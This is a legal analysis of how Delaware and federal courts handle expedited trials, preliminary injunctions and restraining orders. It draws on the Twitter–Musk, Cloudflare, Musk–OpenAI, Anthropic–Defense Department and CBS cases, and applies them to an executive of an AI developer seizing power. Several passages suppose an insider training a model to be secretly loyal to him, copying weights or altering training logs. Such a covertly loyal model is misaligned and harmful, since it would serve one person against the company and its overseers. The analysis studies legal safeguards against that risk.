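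Both sides accepted that the case should move quickly but disagreed about how quickly. Twitter wanted a four-day trial starting on September 19 (Feeley, 2022, *Twitter's Bid to Fast-Track Musk Trial Will Get Hearing July 19*). In *Defendants' Opposition to Plaintiff's Motion to Expedite Proceedings*, Musk's lawyers (Micheletti, Rosenello and colleagues, 2022) asked for a trial on or after February 13, 2023. They argued that October 24, the date after which either side could walk away, did not matter because the agreement extended it automatically once a suit began. The only real deadline, they said, was April 25, 2023, when the banks' promise to lend Musk money for the purchase would expire. They also wanted time to analyse hundreds of terabytes of data about spam accounts and to question 30 to 40 witnesses and at least 12 experts.

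Twitter's lawyers replied three days later in *Plaintiff's Reply in Further Support of Motion to Expedite Proceedings* (2022). They said the number of spam accounts was irrelevant under the agreement, and that the automatic extension existed to protect a seller, not to give more time to a buyer who broke his promise. A trial ending in late February would leave only eight weeks to get a ruling and complete the loan paperwork, some of which Musk himself would have to do. Meanwhile, the agreement let Musk veto some of Twitter's business decisions.

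McCormick heard the arguments on July 19 and, after a ten-minute break, ordered a five-day trial in October, according to WHYY's *Delaware judge sets October trial date for Twitter lawsuit*. "The longer the delay, the greater the risk," she said in her ruling, quoted in KQED's *Judge Sets October Trial Date in Twitter Lawsuit Against Elon Musk* (2022). The financial news service Reorg (2022) reported that she also thought a February trial would leave too little time for her ruling, an appeal and the closing before the loans expired. She noted that the court typically resolves disputes over a public company's failed sale within 60 to 90 days.

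The Delaware Court of Chancery's *Order Governing Case Schedule* (2022), which McCormick signed on July 28, gave the parties these deadlines:

| Step | Deadline | Days after Twitter sued |
|---|---|---|
| Musk's answer and counterclaims | July 29 | 17 |
| Most documents handed over | August 29 | 48 |
| First expert reports | September 9 | 59 |
| End of fact discovery, including depositions | September 12 | 62 |
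| Experts' replies to each other | September 21 | 71 |
| End of expert depositions | September 29 | 79 |
| Start of trial | October 17 | 97 |

McCormick saved time mainly by overlapping the steps and limiting what each side could ask for. Experts had to submit their first reports before the lawyers had finished questioning witnesses. Each side could send only 25 written questions and had seven days to answer the other's requests. Officers and employees had to testify without a subpoena. If one side thought the other was withholding something, it had to email a designated senior lawyer, who had 24 hours to reply. If they had not settled the dispute within 72 hours of that email, the judge could rule against either side based on a letter.

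Although the judge expedited the lawsuit, she scheduled a trial one day longer than Twitter had asked for, and Twitter still had to prove its case. Musk could bring counterclaims, question witnesses under oath and call his own experts. The schedule set no deadline for the judge's decision and left open whether Twitter had to hand over the large data sets that Musk wanted.

A tight schedule also rewards stalling, since losing three weeks hurts an opponent far more in a three-month case than in a three-year one. In a September 2 letter to the judge, Twitter (2022) accused Musk of running out the discovery clock and withholding the most important documents. That was Twitter's account, but Feeley (2022) reports in *A judge halted the Twitter trial* that by October McCormick had ruled against Musk on about half a dozen pre-trial disputes.

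On October 3, two weeks before the trial, Musk offered to buy Twitter at the original price if the court halted the case. Twitter objected because Musk now wanted the purchase to depend on receiving the loans, which a banker had testified he had not yet requested. On October 6 McCormick halted the case until 5 p.m. on October 28 and said she would set a November trial if the deal had not closed by then. Musk completed the purchase on October 27, 107 days after Twitter sued.

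No judge decided whether Musk had to buy Twitter, and he may have given in for reasons other than the trial. But he made his offer after losing several rulings and just before he would have had to defend his position in court. A February trial would have given him four more months to press for a lower price.

### How fast other deal cases went

Twitter's lawyers cited three earlier cases in which one company tried to get out of buying another. The table also includes *FrontFour*, in which stockholders challenged a merger. The time count starts at the request for a fast trial in the first three cases and at the complaint in *FrontFour*.

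| Case | Days to trial | Days to decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *IBP v. Tyson* (2001) | 45 | About 77 | Tyson had to buy IBP |
| *Hexion v. Huntsman* (2008) | 68 | 89 | Hexion had to honour its obligations, but the deal failed |
| *Akorn v. Fresenius* (2018) | 74 | 158 | Fresenius could walk away |
| *FrontFour v. Taube* (2019) | Under 28 | 28 | Directors breached their duties; the court ordered new disclosures |

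The fast schedules did not prevent thorough preparation. According to Twitter's brief, there were 71 depositions in *Hexion* and 54 in *Akorn*, more than Musk's lawyers expected to need in the Twitter case. But Twitter had picked favorable examples, and Musk's lawyers cited two cases from 2020 in which the trial came seven and nine months after the complaint. In the slower one, over an investment in the office company WeWork, the judge refused a fast trial because money would have been an adequate remedy. In the other, *Snow Phipps v. KCAKE*, the plaintiff waited three weeks to renew its request, and the judge set the trial for November instead of September. Even complex business cases in Delaware often reach a judge within six or seven months, according to Fortune (2022), so expediting a trial often saves only a few months.

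Judges still need time to write their opinions after a quick trial. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Akorn, Inc. v. Fresenius Kabi AG* (2018), Vice Chancellor Travis Laster finished hearing the case on July 13, 2018, and ruled on October 1. His opinion ran to 246 pages, according to the law firm Potter Anderson in *Akorn, Inc., v. Fresenius Kabi AG, et al*. The Delaware Supreme Court decided the appeal on December 7 in *Akorn, Inc. v. Fresenius Kabi AG* (2018), more than seven months after Akorn had asked for a fast trial.

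A quick ruling also does not guarantee the result the winner wants. The judge in *Hexion* ordered the buyer to carry out its side of the agreement, but the banks that had promised to finance the purchase refused to lend, and the deal collapsed that December. In *Snow Phipps*, McCormick ordered the buyer to close even though it had lost its loans, as the Fordham Journal of Corporate & Financial Law (2022) explains.

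### Why these cases run fast, and what an insider case would lack

Twitter had a signed contract that dealt with most of the hard questions in advance. According to Twitter's complaint, republished by the technology site HackerNoon (2022), Musk had agreed that a breach would cause irreparable harm. Delaware judges usually enforce such clauses, though they don't have to. HackerNoon's *Twitter May Enforce Musk to Close Deal* (2022) describes another clause, which let Twitter compel Musk to put up his own money and close if the other conditions were met and the bank loans were available. The main question left for trial was whether Musk had a valid reason to walk away.

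Executives at AI developers also sign contracts, but a typical employment or confidentiality agreement aims to stop people from taking secrets to a competitor. It may not clearly cover a chief executive who uses his own authority to have a model trained to serve him. A developer could fill this gap by having its founders and senior executives agree in writing to:

- limits on who may use its strongest models, and for what
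- access logs that they cannot alter, and independent audits
- a clause accepting that a breach would cause irreparable harm
- an expedited trial in Delaware if the company alleges a breach.

If a contract contained a written rule, a judge could ask whether an executive had broken it. Without one, the judge would have to decide whether his stated security reasons were honest, and the business judgment rule would favour him. A fast decision does not require a contract, however. The plaintiffs in *FrontFour* relied on fiduciary duties and had a decision within a month.

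Twitter also controlled its own claim, so its board could hire three leading law firms and sue two business days after Musk's letter arrived. Luigi Crispo, a Twitter stockholder, asked the court for the same order on July 29. In *Crispo v. Musk*, McCormick (2022) dismissed his request on October 11 because the agreement gave ordinary stockholders no right to enforce it. She reasoned that a board must be able to control suits over the company's contracts. An honest board at an AI developer would be in the same position as Twitter's. If the insiders controlled the board, a stockholder would usually have to bring a derivative suit and show that asking the board to sue would have been futile, and the executives' written promises could go unenforced.

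A developer could guard against this by giving someone the insiders don't control the right to enforce those promises. McCormick discussed an earlier case, *Dolan v. Altice*, in which the founders of Cablevision had agreed to sell the company only if the buyer promised to keep its local news business running under an existing plan for at least five years. The founders sued over a promise they had bargained for themselves, rather than over an ordinary stockholder's rights, and the judge let their suit go ahead. An AI developer's contracts could similarly name an independent trust as a beneficiary with the right to sue. The contracts would need to state that right explicitly, because Delaware judges are reluctant to infer one.

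Evidence would be a harder problem in a case about an AI model's secret loyalty. Musk had put his refusal in a letter, so Twitter did not need to uncover a breach. The parties disagreed about spam accounts, but Twitter could argue that the number made no difference under the contract. In a secret loyalty case, the whole case would depend on the technical dispute. Experts would need access to the model's weights, training data and logs, and might not reach a firm conclusion in the roughly six weeks that Twitter's experts had. Insiders who ran the company's systems could also alter the logs before handing them over.

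The low standard for expedition would help here, because the plaintiff needs only a colorable, or plausible, claim. An engineer's sworn statement that the chief executive had ordered unapproved training runs, backed by a few logs, would probably be enough. If the judge then granted a fast schedule, the plaintiff could get internal messages within weeks, whereas the trust that asked for Amazon's records spent three years in litigation over a narrower set of documents. Without the engineer's evidence, the plaintiff would be in the same position as the VitalSpring stockholder, whose fears a judge dismissed as speculative.

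Deal cases usually come with a deadline, such as the expiry of Musk's loans. The date need not be certain, since McCormick ordered a fast schedule in the Paramount case without knowing when the merger would close. But everyone knew a merger was coming, whereas secret misuse of a model has no announced date and might do its harm gradually. A plaintiff could look for a scheduled event that would make matters worse, such as a large training run, the delivery of a model to a military customer or a stockholder vote. Exclusive access that had already lasted a year would be hard to present as an emergency.

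Musk also had a great deal to lose by defying the court. Trial lawyer David Lurie told Law & Crime that Musk was an American citizen with his wealth in American companies, and could not shield himself from a court's authority (*Delaware Chancellor Agrees to Fast-Track Twitter's Contract Fight with Elon Musk*, 2022). Most AI founders are in a similar position, since their fortunes consist largely of shares in companies that American courts can reach. This would put pressure on an executive who wanted to keep his wealth and go on doing business, but much less on one who expected to be beyond the reach of any court by the time of the trial.

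Even if an insider case had all these features, the wait would be more dangerous than it was for Twitter. Musk's breach was refusing to buy the company, and Twitter kept running its own business for those 97 days. An insider who still had access to the models could use that time to train a successor, copy the weights or hide what he had done. Unless the board had already cut off his access, the plaintiff would need an order restricting him until the trial, and would have to meet a higher standard of proof to get it.

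## Preliminary injunctions: stopping a founder's plan before it closes

A preliminary injunction is the usual way to restrain a defendant until trial. It can stop a company from closing a transaction or bar an executive from using a system. A plaintiff needs much more evidence to get one than to get an expedited trial, because the order restrains the defendant before any court has found wrongdoing.

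In October 2026, 133 days after the first stockholders sued, the Court of Chancery used a preliminary injunction to stop the founders of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, from locking in their control. A federal judge in California granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction against the Department of Defense in 17 days. Elon Musk failed to get one against OpenAI, which completed the restructuring he opposed before his case reached trial.

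### The three-part test

A plaintiff in Delaware must show:

- a reasonable probability of winning at trial
- irreparable harm if the judge does not act before then
- a balance of equities in the plaintiff's favour, meaning that refusing the order would do more harm than granting it.

A judge can expedite a case on a plausible claim alone, but must predict the outcome from evidence before granting an injunction. A plaintiff who wins an injunction can still lose at trial. A strong showing on one part of the test for an injunction can make up for a weaker showing on another, but a plaintiff who shows no irreparable harm will not get one.

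When judges balance the equities, they consider the plaintiff's own conduct and whether the people affected can protect themselves. HoldCo, an activist investor, encouraged the bank Comerica to look for a buyer, then asked a judge to block its merger with Fifth Third, another bank, but the judge refused. Sidley's *Activist That Encouraged Merger Only To Change Its Mind Denied “Extraordinary Remedy”* (2026) explains that Delaware judges hesitate to block a merger when stockholders can choose for themselves, particularly if nobody has made a higher bid. That reasoning carries less weight when the insiders hold most of the votes.

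Plaintiffs usually also have to post security, which compensates the defendant if the injunction turns out to be a mistake. Barring one executive from using a model would cost an AI developer little, but halting a large training run could leave millions of dollars' worth of computing time unused each day, and the company would ask for security to cover that loss. A plaintiff would therefore do better to ask for a narrow order.

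### From motion to order

The plaintiff files a complaint, a motion for the injunction and usually a motion to expedite. If the judge agrees to move quickly, the parties get several weeks of discovery, limited to what the judge needs to rule on the injunction. They exchange board minutes, emails and messages, and question the main witnesses under oath. Each side then files a brief with exhibits, and the judge hears the lawyers' arguments, often without live witnesses.

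A hearing within a month or two is fast. On April 30, 2026, a vice chancellor refused to immediately stop Ralph Duda III, a former fishing-gear executive, from running a new fishing-products business. The judge instead expedited the case, with an injunction hearing in about 45 days, according to Rutz's *Fishing Gear Founder Beats Immediate TRO Bid* (2026). A judge does not have to rule on the day of the hearing, and in a complicated case the opinion can take weeks.

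Discovery may matter as much as the hearing for a plaintiff who suspects more than it can prove. Cloudflare's stockholders won largely on messages and notes that they could not have seen before they sued.

### The Cloudflare founders' plan

Cloudflare's co-founders, Matthew Prince and Michelle Zatlyn, own stock that carries ten votes a share. Their combined voting power peaked at 60% in 2021 and had fallen to 50.3% by June 2026, according to the National Law Review. It fell because they sold shares and the company issued new ones. At that rate they would have lost their majority by December.

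In October 2025 the board formed a committee of three directors to consider changing the company's share structure. The committee approved a plan that would let the founders sell stock without giving up much control. Suppose a founder owned 100 of the ten-vote shares, for a total of 1,000 votes. Under the existing structure, the founder would lose 500 votes by selling half of them. Under the plan, the founder would swap all 100 for 100 ordinary shares with one vote each, plus 100 preferred shares with nine votes each and almost no economic value. The company would then issue one new nonvoting share for every ordinary share. The founder could sell all 100 nonvoting shares, worth roughly half the stake, and still have 1,000 votes.

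Two small Cloudflare stockholders sued on June 5, 2026, saying the founders could keep control while selling down to as little as 2% of the company, according to Bloomberg Law's *Cloudflare’s Restructuring Draws Legal Challenges From Investors* (2026). An expert for the plaintiffs later estimated that the plan was worth more than $4 billion to the founders. Cloudflare argued that the plan was a fair way to keep its longtime leaders engaged, as Rutz's *Cloudflare Investors Seek Block On Founder Control Plan* (2026) reports.

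Stockholders voted on parts of the plan, but the founders' own votes guaranteed the result. Holders of less than 18% of the voting power not held by the founders supported those parts, and the two main firms that advise investors on voting, ISS and Glass Lewis, had recommended against them.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Days after the first suits |
|---|---|---|
| June 5 | Stockholders sue | 0 |
| August 12 | Stockholders urge the court to block the plan | 68 |
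| October 16 | Vice Chancellor Travis Laster grants the injunction | 133 |
| November 3 | Laster supports an immediate appeal | 151 |
| November 6 | The Delaware Supreme Court issues an order in the appeal | 154 |

By the time Laster ruled, the parties had assembled more than 160 exhibits and evidence from eight fact witnesses and three experts. He readily found irreparable harm, because no court could unwind the plan once it closed and innocent buyers owned the new shares. If he halted the plan and the founders later won, they could still carry it out. The balance of equities therefore also favored an injunction, and the only remaining question was whether the stockholders would probably win.

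### Section 144 and its safe harbor

The founders had a defence that did not exist before March 2025. Delaware judges traditionally reviewed a deal between a company and its controlling stockholder for entire fairness, which required the defendants to prove that the price and process were fair. In *In re Match Group* (2024), the Delaware Supreme Court held that defendants could avoid this review only if disinterested directors and a majority of disinterested stockholders both approved the deal.

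Delaware's legislature responded by amending section 144 of its corporation statute. Either approval is now enough unless the deal would take the company private, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Lessons On Director Independence From In Re Cloudflare* (2026) explains. A qualifying deal is in a safe harbor, so a judge cannot block it or award damages on the ground that the controller was on both sides.

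Cloudflare's founders had little support among other stockholders, so they had to rely on the committee. Its members had to be disinterested, know the material facts, and have the power to negotiate and reject the plan. They also had to approve it in good faith and without gross negligence.

The stockholders first argued that the safe harbor did not apply. Section 144 leaves judges free to issue injunctions against devices meant to prevent a change of control, and the founders were about to lose their majority. Laster thought both sides had offered reasonable readings of that clause. Relying partly on commentary by Delaware lawyers, he decided that it covers only the defences that judges already scrutinised closely, such as poison pills, which make hostile takeovers extremely expensive, and interference with director elections. Otherwise, stockholders could avoid the safe harbor just by asking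 for an injunction before a deal closed.

They also argued that two of the committee's three members were too close to the founders. One, an executive at a fund that had invested in Cloudflare, had attended Prince's wedding and spent a Thanksgiving with him and his in-laws. The other, a Harvard Business School professor, had taught both founders and stayed at Prince's home in Lisbon. But the amended law strongly presumes that a listed company's directors are disinterested if the board has found them independent under stock exchange rules. A plaintiff can overcome the presumption only with "substantial and particularized facts" about a director's interests or relationships, and Laster thought these plaintiffs probably could not do so.

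The stockholders still had a chance only on the good-faith condition. The presumption does not cover good faith, and a judge can't settle that question by checking a list of relationships, because it depends on what the directors believed.

The amendments also define a controlling stockholder, and Laster applied that definition in another case on October 28. An investor in R1 RCM, a healthcare billing company, held about 29.4% of the stock and had a contractual right to nominate most of the board. The company had also promised to help elect its nominees. Legal 500's *Delaware’s New Safe Harbor Statute* (2026) reports that this made the investor a controlling stockholder, even though it held less than a third of the votes. An investor with similar rights at an AI developer would owe the company fiduciary duties. The trust that generally elects most of Anthropic's directors might also be a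 controlling stockholder, although its trustees have no financial interest in the company.

### The evidence of bad faith

Cloudflare's committee hired a law firm and an investment bank, met 18 times in six months and kept hundreds of pages of minutes and presentations. A stockholder who had inspected only those records might have found nothing wrong.

Discovery turned up the bank's private notes, which mentioned a need to "figure out the narrative" and make sure there were "gets" for the founders. After Prince said he "loved" one structure, the committee pursued only that one. A committee member asked an AI chatbot to research the benefits of founder control, but not the drawbacks.

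At a dinner in Lisbon, a committee member told Prince, without the committee's permission, that it would eventually agree to what the founders wanted. When its next proposal fell short, Prince sent the member a series of angry late-night texts, called him a liar and threatened to resign. Two directors who were not on the committee then intervened. The committee finally required the founders to keep 40% of capital at risk, the figure Prince had said he expected.

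The committee members, the founders and their allies on the board had also used the messaging app Signal, set to delete some messages after a day. Lawyers had warned them that a lawsuit was likely, but nobody turned off the deletion until June 5, the day the first stockholders sued. One group chat was called "Progress Committee" and another was titled with a bus emoji, which Laster took to mean that everyone needed to get on the bus. Witnesses denied discussing anything important in the chats, but the surviving messages suggested they had.

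According to Legal 500, Laster held that directors act in good faith only if they honestly believe that a decision serves the company and its stockholders. Their reason for acting without that belief doesn't matter, so a director who gives in to keep the peace can be as much at fault as one who hopes to profit. He found a reasonable probability that the committee had a "controlled mindset," a phrase from a 2011 case in which a well-advised committee considered only what the controlling stockholder had proposed.

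Deleting evidence can also count against the person who does it. In May 2026 the Court of Chancery sanctioned Vince McMahon and other senior officers of World Wrestling Entertainment, mostly over Signal messages. The court presumed a narrow set of facts and applied a heightened standard of proof, according to Mealey's *Delaware Chancery Court Imposes Sanctions For Spoliation Of Signal Messages* (2026). A judge could similarly sanction an AI executive who deleted training logs. A presumption might win the case, but it would not tell the company what the executive had trained its model to do.

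### Sonnenfeld's criticism and the appeal

Jeffrey Sonnenfeld and Steven Tian argue in *Cloudflare's appeal won't fix what's broken in Delaware's Chancery Court* (2026) that Laster invented a stricter standard than the legislature intended. They cite Delaware Supreme Court decisions, the most prominent being the 2006 Disney case, that describe bad faith as intentionally failing to do one's duty or consciously disregarding it. On their reading, a plaintiff must show that a majority of the directors, assessed individually, knowingly did wrong. They say the Signal messages could have had an innocent purpose, keeping strategic information from competitors, and they consider a chief executive's temper irrelevant.

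Cloudflare's committee hired Sonnenfeld as an expert, knowing that he favoured share structures that give founders extra votes, according to the National Law Review. Laster treated that choice as evidence against the committee.

The legal argument is still serious. If directors can lose the safe harbor because a judge infers the wrong state of mind from their notes and texts, companies will find it much harder to predict whether a deal is safe. But the article gives the evidence less weight than it deserves. The bank's notes and the committee's decision to pursue only the structure Prince loved support Laster's inference more strongly than Prince's temper does. Laster was also ruling on probability, and the committee could still persuade him at trial that it had acted in good faith.

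A losing party normally has to wait for the final judgment to appeal. Laster backed an immediate appeal because he thought the Delaware Supreme Court should decide whether the older test still applies, according to Rutz's *Del. Judge Backs Cloudflare Appeal Over Founder Control* (2026). Mayer Brown's *Cloudflare* (2026) lists the two questions he sent to the justices: whether the *Disney* standard is still relevant, and whether a court should assess good faith for the committee as a whole or for each director. The Supreme Court expedited the appeal, and by November 19 Cloudflare had asked it to revive the plan, according to Cedar News' *Cloudflare Asks Top Delaware Court to Revive Stock Restructuring* (2026).

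The answer could affect an insider power grab that involves a transaction. Suppose the founder of an AI developer proposed that the developer license its strongest model exclusively to another company he controlled, and three directors approved. If good faith requires an honest belief that the deal is good for the developer, a stockholder might stop the licence with evidence that the directors feared the founder. If the justices require proof that each director knowingly did wrong, that evidence might not be enough. Neither answer would protect a founder who gave himself the model in secret, because a committee must know the material facts about a deal before approving it.

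### Meta's share plan

Meta's stockholders sued over a plan to create nonvoting shares within 11 days of the Cloudflare ruling. Rutz's *Catching Up With Delaware's Chancery Court* (2026) describes the two disputes as similar. Meta has since agreed not to issue the shares until after the April trial, so the stockholders probably no longer need their January 2027 injunction hearing.

Meta may have had several reasons to wait. The hearing would have exposed its directors' messages to the kind of scrutiny Cloudflare's had received, and a loss would have produced an unfavourable opinion before trial. The delay also gives the Delaware Supreme Court time to clarify the law. Defendants often agree to a standstill for reasons like these, and it protects the plaintiffs as effectively as an injunction would while the defendants keep to it. But Meta could put off issuing shares without abandoning its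 plan, whereas someone who needed the next four months to finish a power grab would have no reason to agree to a standstill.

### Musk v. OpenAI and the cost of waiting

Musk co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and left its board in 2018. In February 2024 he sued the company and its leaders in a California state court, claiming they had abandoned its founding mission. He dropped that suit in June and filed another in federal court in August. At the end of November he asked for a preliminary injunction to stop OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company.

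To get a preliminary injunction in federal court, a plaintiff generally has to show that it is likely to win, that it faces irreparable harm without the injunction, that the balance of equities favours it, and that the injunction would serve the public interest. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused Musk's request on March 4, 2025. She thought the evidence on his main claim could support either side. She offered him an early trial in autumn 2025 but later scheduled it for spring 2026.

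The refusal left OpenAI free to complete its restructuring, which it did in October 2025, about six months before the trial. By then it had a new certificate of incorporation, investors held shares under the new structure, and two state attorneys general had negotiated terms. To undo the change, a judge would have had to consider many people outside the lawsuit. The Tesla pay case, in which the Delaware Supreme Court refused to cancel options that Musk had already earned, shows how hard it can be to reverse a completed deal.

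The case went to trial in April and May 2026. Musk lost because he had brought his claims too late.

Legislatures set limitation periods, which usually start when the plaintiff learned of the wrong or should have. Courts of equity also apply laches, a defence against a plaintiff whose unreasonable delay has unfairly harmed the defendant. For breaches of fiduciary duty, Delaware judges normally use three years as a guideline, but they can pause that period while insiders conceal what they did.

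Stockholders who wait too long to sue can be barred from challenging an agreement that gives a founder power over the board. In 2014 the investment bank Moelis & Company signed such an agreement with its founder, covering decision-making and who sat on the board. A pension fund challenged it in 2023, and the Court of Chancery struck down much of it. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed in January 2026, holding that the provisions were not automatically void and that laches, the doctrine that bars claims brought too late, could therefore defeat the fund's claims (Goodwin, 2026). If an AI developer's founders disclosed a similar agreement when the company listed its shares, stockholders who ignored it for several years might lose the chance to challenge it, even if it seemed harmless when they bought their shares.

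Under these rules, a stockholder with weak evidence who seeks an injunction early may fail to show a probability of success, but one who spends a year gathering proof will struggle to convince a judge that the harm is imminent. If a plaintiff discovered a secret loyalty in a model, the time during which it was concealed would probably not count as delay. A plaintiff challenging access restrictions that a company had announced openly could not rely on concealment, even if insiders began to abuse the restrictions only years later, although the abuse itself would give rise to a new claim.

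### Anthropic's injunction against the Department of Defense

Courts can rule much faster when the defendant has acted in public. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Department of Defense use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. On February 27, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the department would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a supplier out of military contracts. Anthropic sued in federal court in California on March 9. Judge Rita Lin held a hearing on March 24 and granted a preliminary injunction two days later.

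Lin found that Anthropic was likely to prove that the government had retaliated against it for criticising the government's position. Officials had publicly announced and explained their decision, so unlike Laster in the Cloudflare case, she didn't have to reconstruct private conversations. She delayed her order for a week so the government could appeal, which it did.

The injunction also did not cover a related designation, made under a different statute, which Anthropic had to challenge in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. On April 8, within two weeks of the injunction, that court considered much the same harm but refused to suspend the designation while it heard the case. The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but they gave more weight to the military's freedom to choose its AI suppliers during a conflict. They agreed to hear the case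 quickly, with arguments in May.

### Which insider moves an injunction could stop

An injunction works best against an announced step that has not yet closed and that a court could not undo afterwards. Cloudflare's and Meta's plans both met these conditions. Because the founders needed a stockholder vote and new shares, they had to document their plans, and a judge could stop either plan by ordering a few people not to complete it.

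Some routes to power at an AI developer would involve similar steps, such as selling the company's models to a business the insiders own, merging with a friendlier company, moving to another state, or amending the charter to remove an independent trust's right to choose directors. Each step needs signatures and usually a vote or a public filing. A plaintiff could show a judge the terms of the deal and explain why it would be hard to reverse.

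Training a model to serve one executive needs none of this. The harm might be complete before anyone filed a motion, and an order not to train the model would then be useless. A judge could still forbid the executive to use or copy the model, but the plaintiff would first need to show that it was probably secretly loyal to the executive. Weeks of expedited discovery might produce enough evidence if the judge gave the plaintiff's experts access to the model and its training records.

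Before trial, an order that requires action is also harder to get than one that forbids it. In *C&J Energy Services v. City of Miami* (2014), the Court of Chancery halted a merger vote for 30 days and told the company to look for other buyers in the meantime. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed within four weeks, holding that a judge can impose this kind of duty only after a trial or on undisputed facts. The rule would make it difficult to force insiders to retrain a model or hand over its weights after only a preliminary hearing. A plaintiff should therefore ask the judge to forbid particular acts, such as using certain accounts, moving the weights off the company's servers or starting a new training run without the board's approval.

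Even a well-drafted request takes time. The Cloudflare stockholders could wait 133 days because the plan had not closed. But if a stockholder learned on Monday that an executive meant to copy the model weights on Friday, even a hearing in 45 days would be too late.

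## Temporary restraining orders: relief within days

A plaintiff who expects the harm within days needs a temporary restraining order (TRO), an emergency order that freezes the situation. A judge can grant one on less evidence than a preliminary injunction requires, because it lasts only days or weeks. When the broadcaster CBS sued its controlling stockholder in May 2018, the stockholder changed the company's bylaws in its own favour within two days of the complaint, and the Court of Chancery ruled on the third.

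### From the papers to the order

Court of Chancery Rule 65 governs requests for temporary restraining orders. The Delaware Court of Chancery (2026) revised its wording in May, effective June 1, and the new text closely follows Federal Rule 65.

The plaintiff files a complaint, a motion, a proposed order and sworn evidence. The evidence can be an affidavit or the complaint itself, if someone swears to its facts. In the CBS case, the directors behind the suit and a company representative swore to the complaint. At an AI developer, the best affidavit would come from an engineer who had seen the training job or the file transfer and could attach the logs.

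The plaintiff's lawyers normally warn the other side. *Chancery Applies Preliminary Injunction Standard to a Motion for a TRO* (2011) explains that Chancery judges expect this and ask about it when they schedule the hearing. A judge can waive notice only if sworn facts clearly show that irreparable injury would happen before the defendant could respond. The plaintiff must also certify what it did to give notice and why the judge should not require it. Proof that an executive could copy the weights within an hour of hearing about the suit might justify a waiver, but a general suspicion that he would react badly probably would not. A board that sues in the company's name can more simply disable the executive's accounts first and have its lawyers give notice afterwards.

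The court is considered open at all hours for filing papers and issuing orders, though clerks staff its office only on working days. The hearing is usually a short argument between lawyers, without witnesses. An order must state the judge's reasons and describe the forbidden acts in reasonable detail. It takes effect as soon as the plaintiff gives security, and an appeal does not automatically suspend it.

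| | Court of Chancery | Federal courts |
|---|---|---|
| Longest first period, if the defendant had no notice | 10 days | 14 days |
| Extension for good cause | Up to 30 more days | Up to 14 more days |
| Longer extension | If the defendant agrees | If the defendant agrees |
| Warning a defendant must give before asking the judge to end the order | Two days, or less if the judge allows | Two days, or less if the judge allows |
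| Strength of claim the plaintiff must usually show | Colorable | Likely to succeed |

After granting an order without notice to the defendant, the judge must hold a preliminary injunction hearing at the earliest possible time. When the defendant has had notice, the Chancery rule sets no maximum length for the order, and the judge chooses the end date.

### A light test for the claim and a strict one for the harm

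In the Court of Chancery, the plaintiff must show a colorable claim and a likelihood of imminent, irreparable harm. It must also show that it would suffer more without the order than the defendant would under it. A claim is colorable if it is not frivolous, as with a request for a fast trial. Vice Chancellor Sam Glasscock (2018) called this requirement "exceedingly easy to satisfy" in *CapStack Nashville 3 LLC et al. v. MACC Venture Partners et al*. Federal judges generally apply the preliminary injunction test instead, so a plaintiff with a plausible claim but little evidence would do better in Chancery.

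Most requests therefore depend on how imminent the harm is. In the Paramount case, McCormick took 16 days to refuse the pension funds a TRO, which is slow for an emergency remedy, but the merger had no closing date, so no harm was imminent.

Delay can defeat a request for a TRO too. In *Dweck v. Nasser Kids International*, the plaintiff waited four months after suing to ask for a TRO. The judge refused, partly because of that delay, according to *Interlocutory Appeals and TRO Standard* (2005). Defendants also use delay to argue that the judge should require the stronger evidence needed for a preliminary injunction.

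Some requests fail even when the claim is colorable. In *CapStack*, investors in Nashville apartment buildings asked the court to stop their business partners from accusing one of them of misconduct to other investors and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Glasscock refused, partly because the accusations were already in the public court file, and held that silencing someone on a merely colorable claim would violate constitutional protections for speech. A judge might readily bar an AI executive from a computing cluster, but probably not from campaigning in public, even with speeches written by the company's model.

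### CBS v. National Amusements, day by day

Shari Redstone controlled about 79.6% of CBS's votes through her family's company, National Amusements, which owned only about 10.3% of CBS's economic value. She wanted CBS to merge with Viacom, another media company she controlled. CBS's independent directors feared that she would replace them to force the merger through.

Directors of CBS planned a board vote on a dividend of voting shares for all stockholders, which would cut National Amusements' voting power to 17% without changing its economic stake. The dividend would take effect only if the Delaware courts approved it. The directors asked the court to stop Redstone from changing the board or the bylaws before the vote. In *CBS Corporation, et al. v. National Amusements, Inc., et al*, Chancellor Andre Bouchard (2018) described what followed.

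| May 2018 | Event |
|---|---|
| Sunday 13 | A committee of independent CBS directors rejects the merger |
| Monday 14 | CBS and five directors sue and ask for a TRO; about two hours later the court schedules a hearing |
| Wednesday 16, about 1 p.m. | National Amusements informs the court that it has changed CBS's bylaws |
| Wednesday 16, 2 p.m. | The hearing begins; at its end, Bouchard freezes matters until he can rule |
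| Thursday 17 | Bouchard refuses the TRO and lifts the freeze |
| Thursday 17, 5 p.m. | Scheduled start of the board meeting |

Under the new bylaw, 90% of the directors had to approve any dividend at two meetings at least 20 business days apart. CBS had 14 directors, so 13 would have to agree, and National Amusements had designated three of the 14. National Amusements adopted the bylaw by signing written consents, without calling a stockholder meeting.

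Bouchard called this "self-help" and entered the order CBS had asked for, but only to protect the court's jurisdiction while he considered the TRO request (Associated Press, 2018). The order lasted less than 24 hours. He denied the TRO shortly before noon on Thursday, and CBS announced that it would hold its board meeting anyway, according to Courthouse News' *Judge Denies CBS Request for TRO in Redstone Case*.

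Bouchard readily accepted that the plaintiffs had a plausible claim. CBS had told investors for years that an independent board ran the company, and Redstone had allegedly undermined the board by talking to possible replacements for the chief executive and by telling a potential buyer not to make an offer. But he found that the plaintiffs had not shown irreparable harm, because the court could later strike down the bylaw, reverse an improper removal of directors and grant relief against a disloyal merger. He accepted that such litigation would take time and could be "distracting and messy."

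The balance of hardships also favoured Redstone. In *Adlerstein v. Wertheimer*, the court had recognised a controlling stockholder's right to act first when a board threatens its control. Bouchard noted that other decisions might allow a board to dilute a controller who is about to harm the company, and that directors might need some time to do it. He had no time to reconcile the two lines of cases, and nobody had found a precedent for the order CBS wanted.

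The parties settled after intensive expedited discovery, according to *In re CBS Corporation Litigation*, a summary by Ross Aronstam & Moritz, one of CBS's law firms. CBS and Viacom merged in December 2019.

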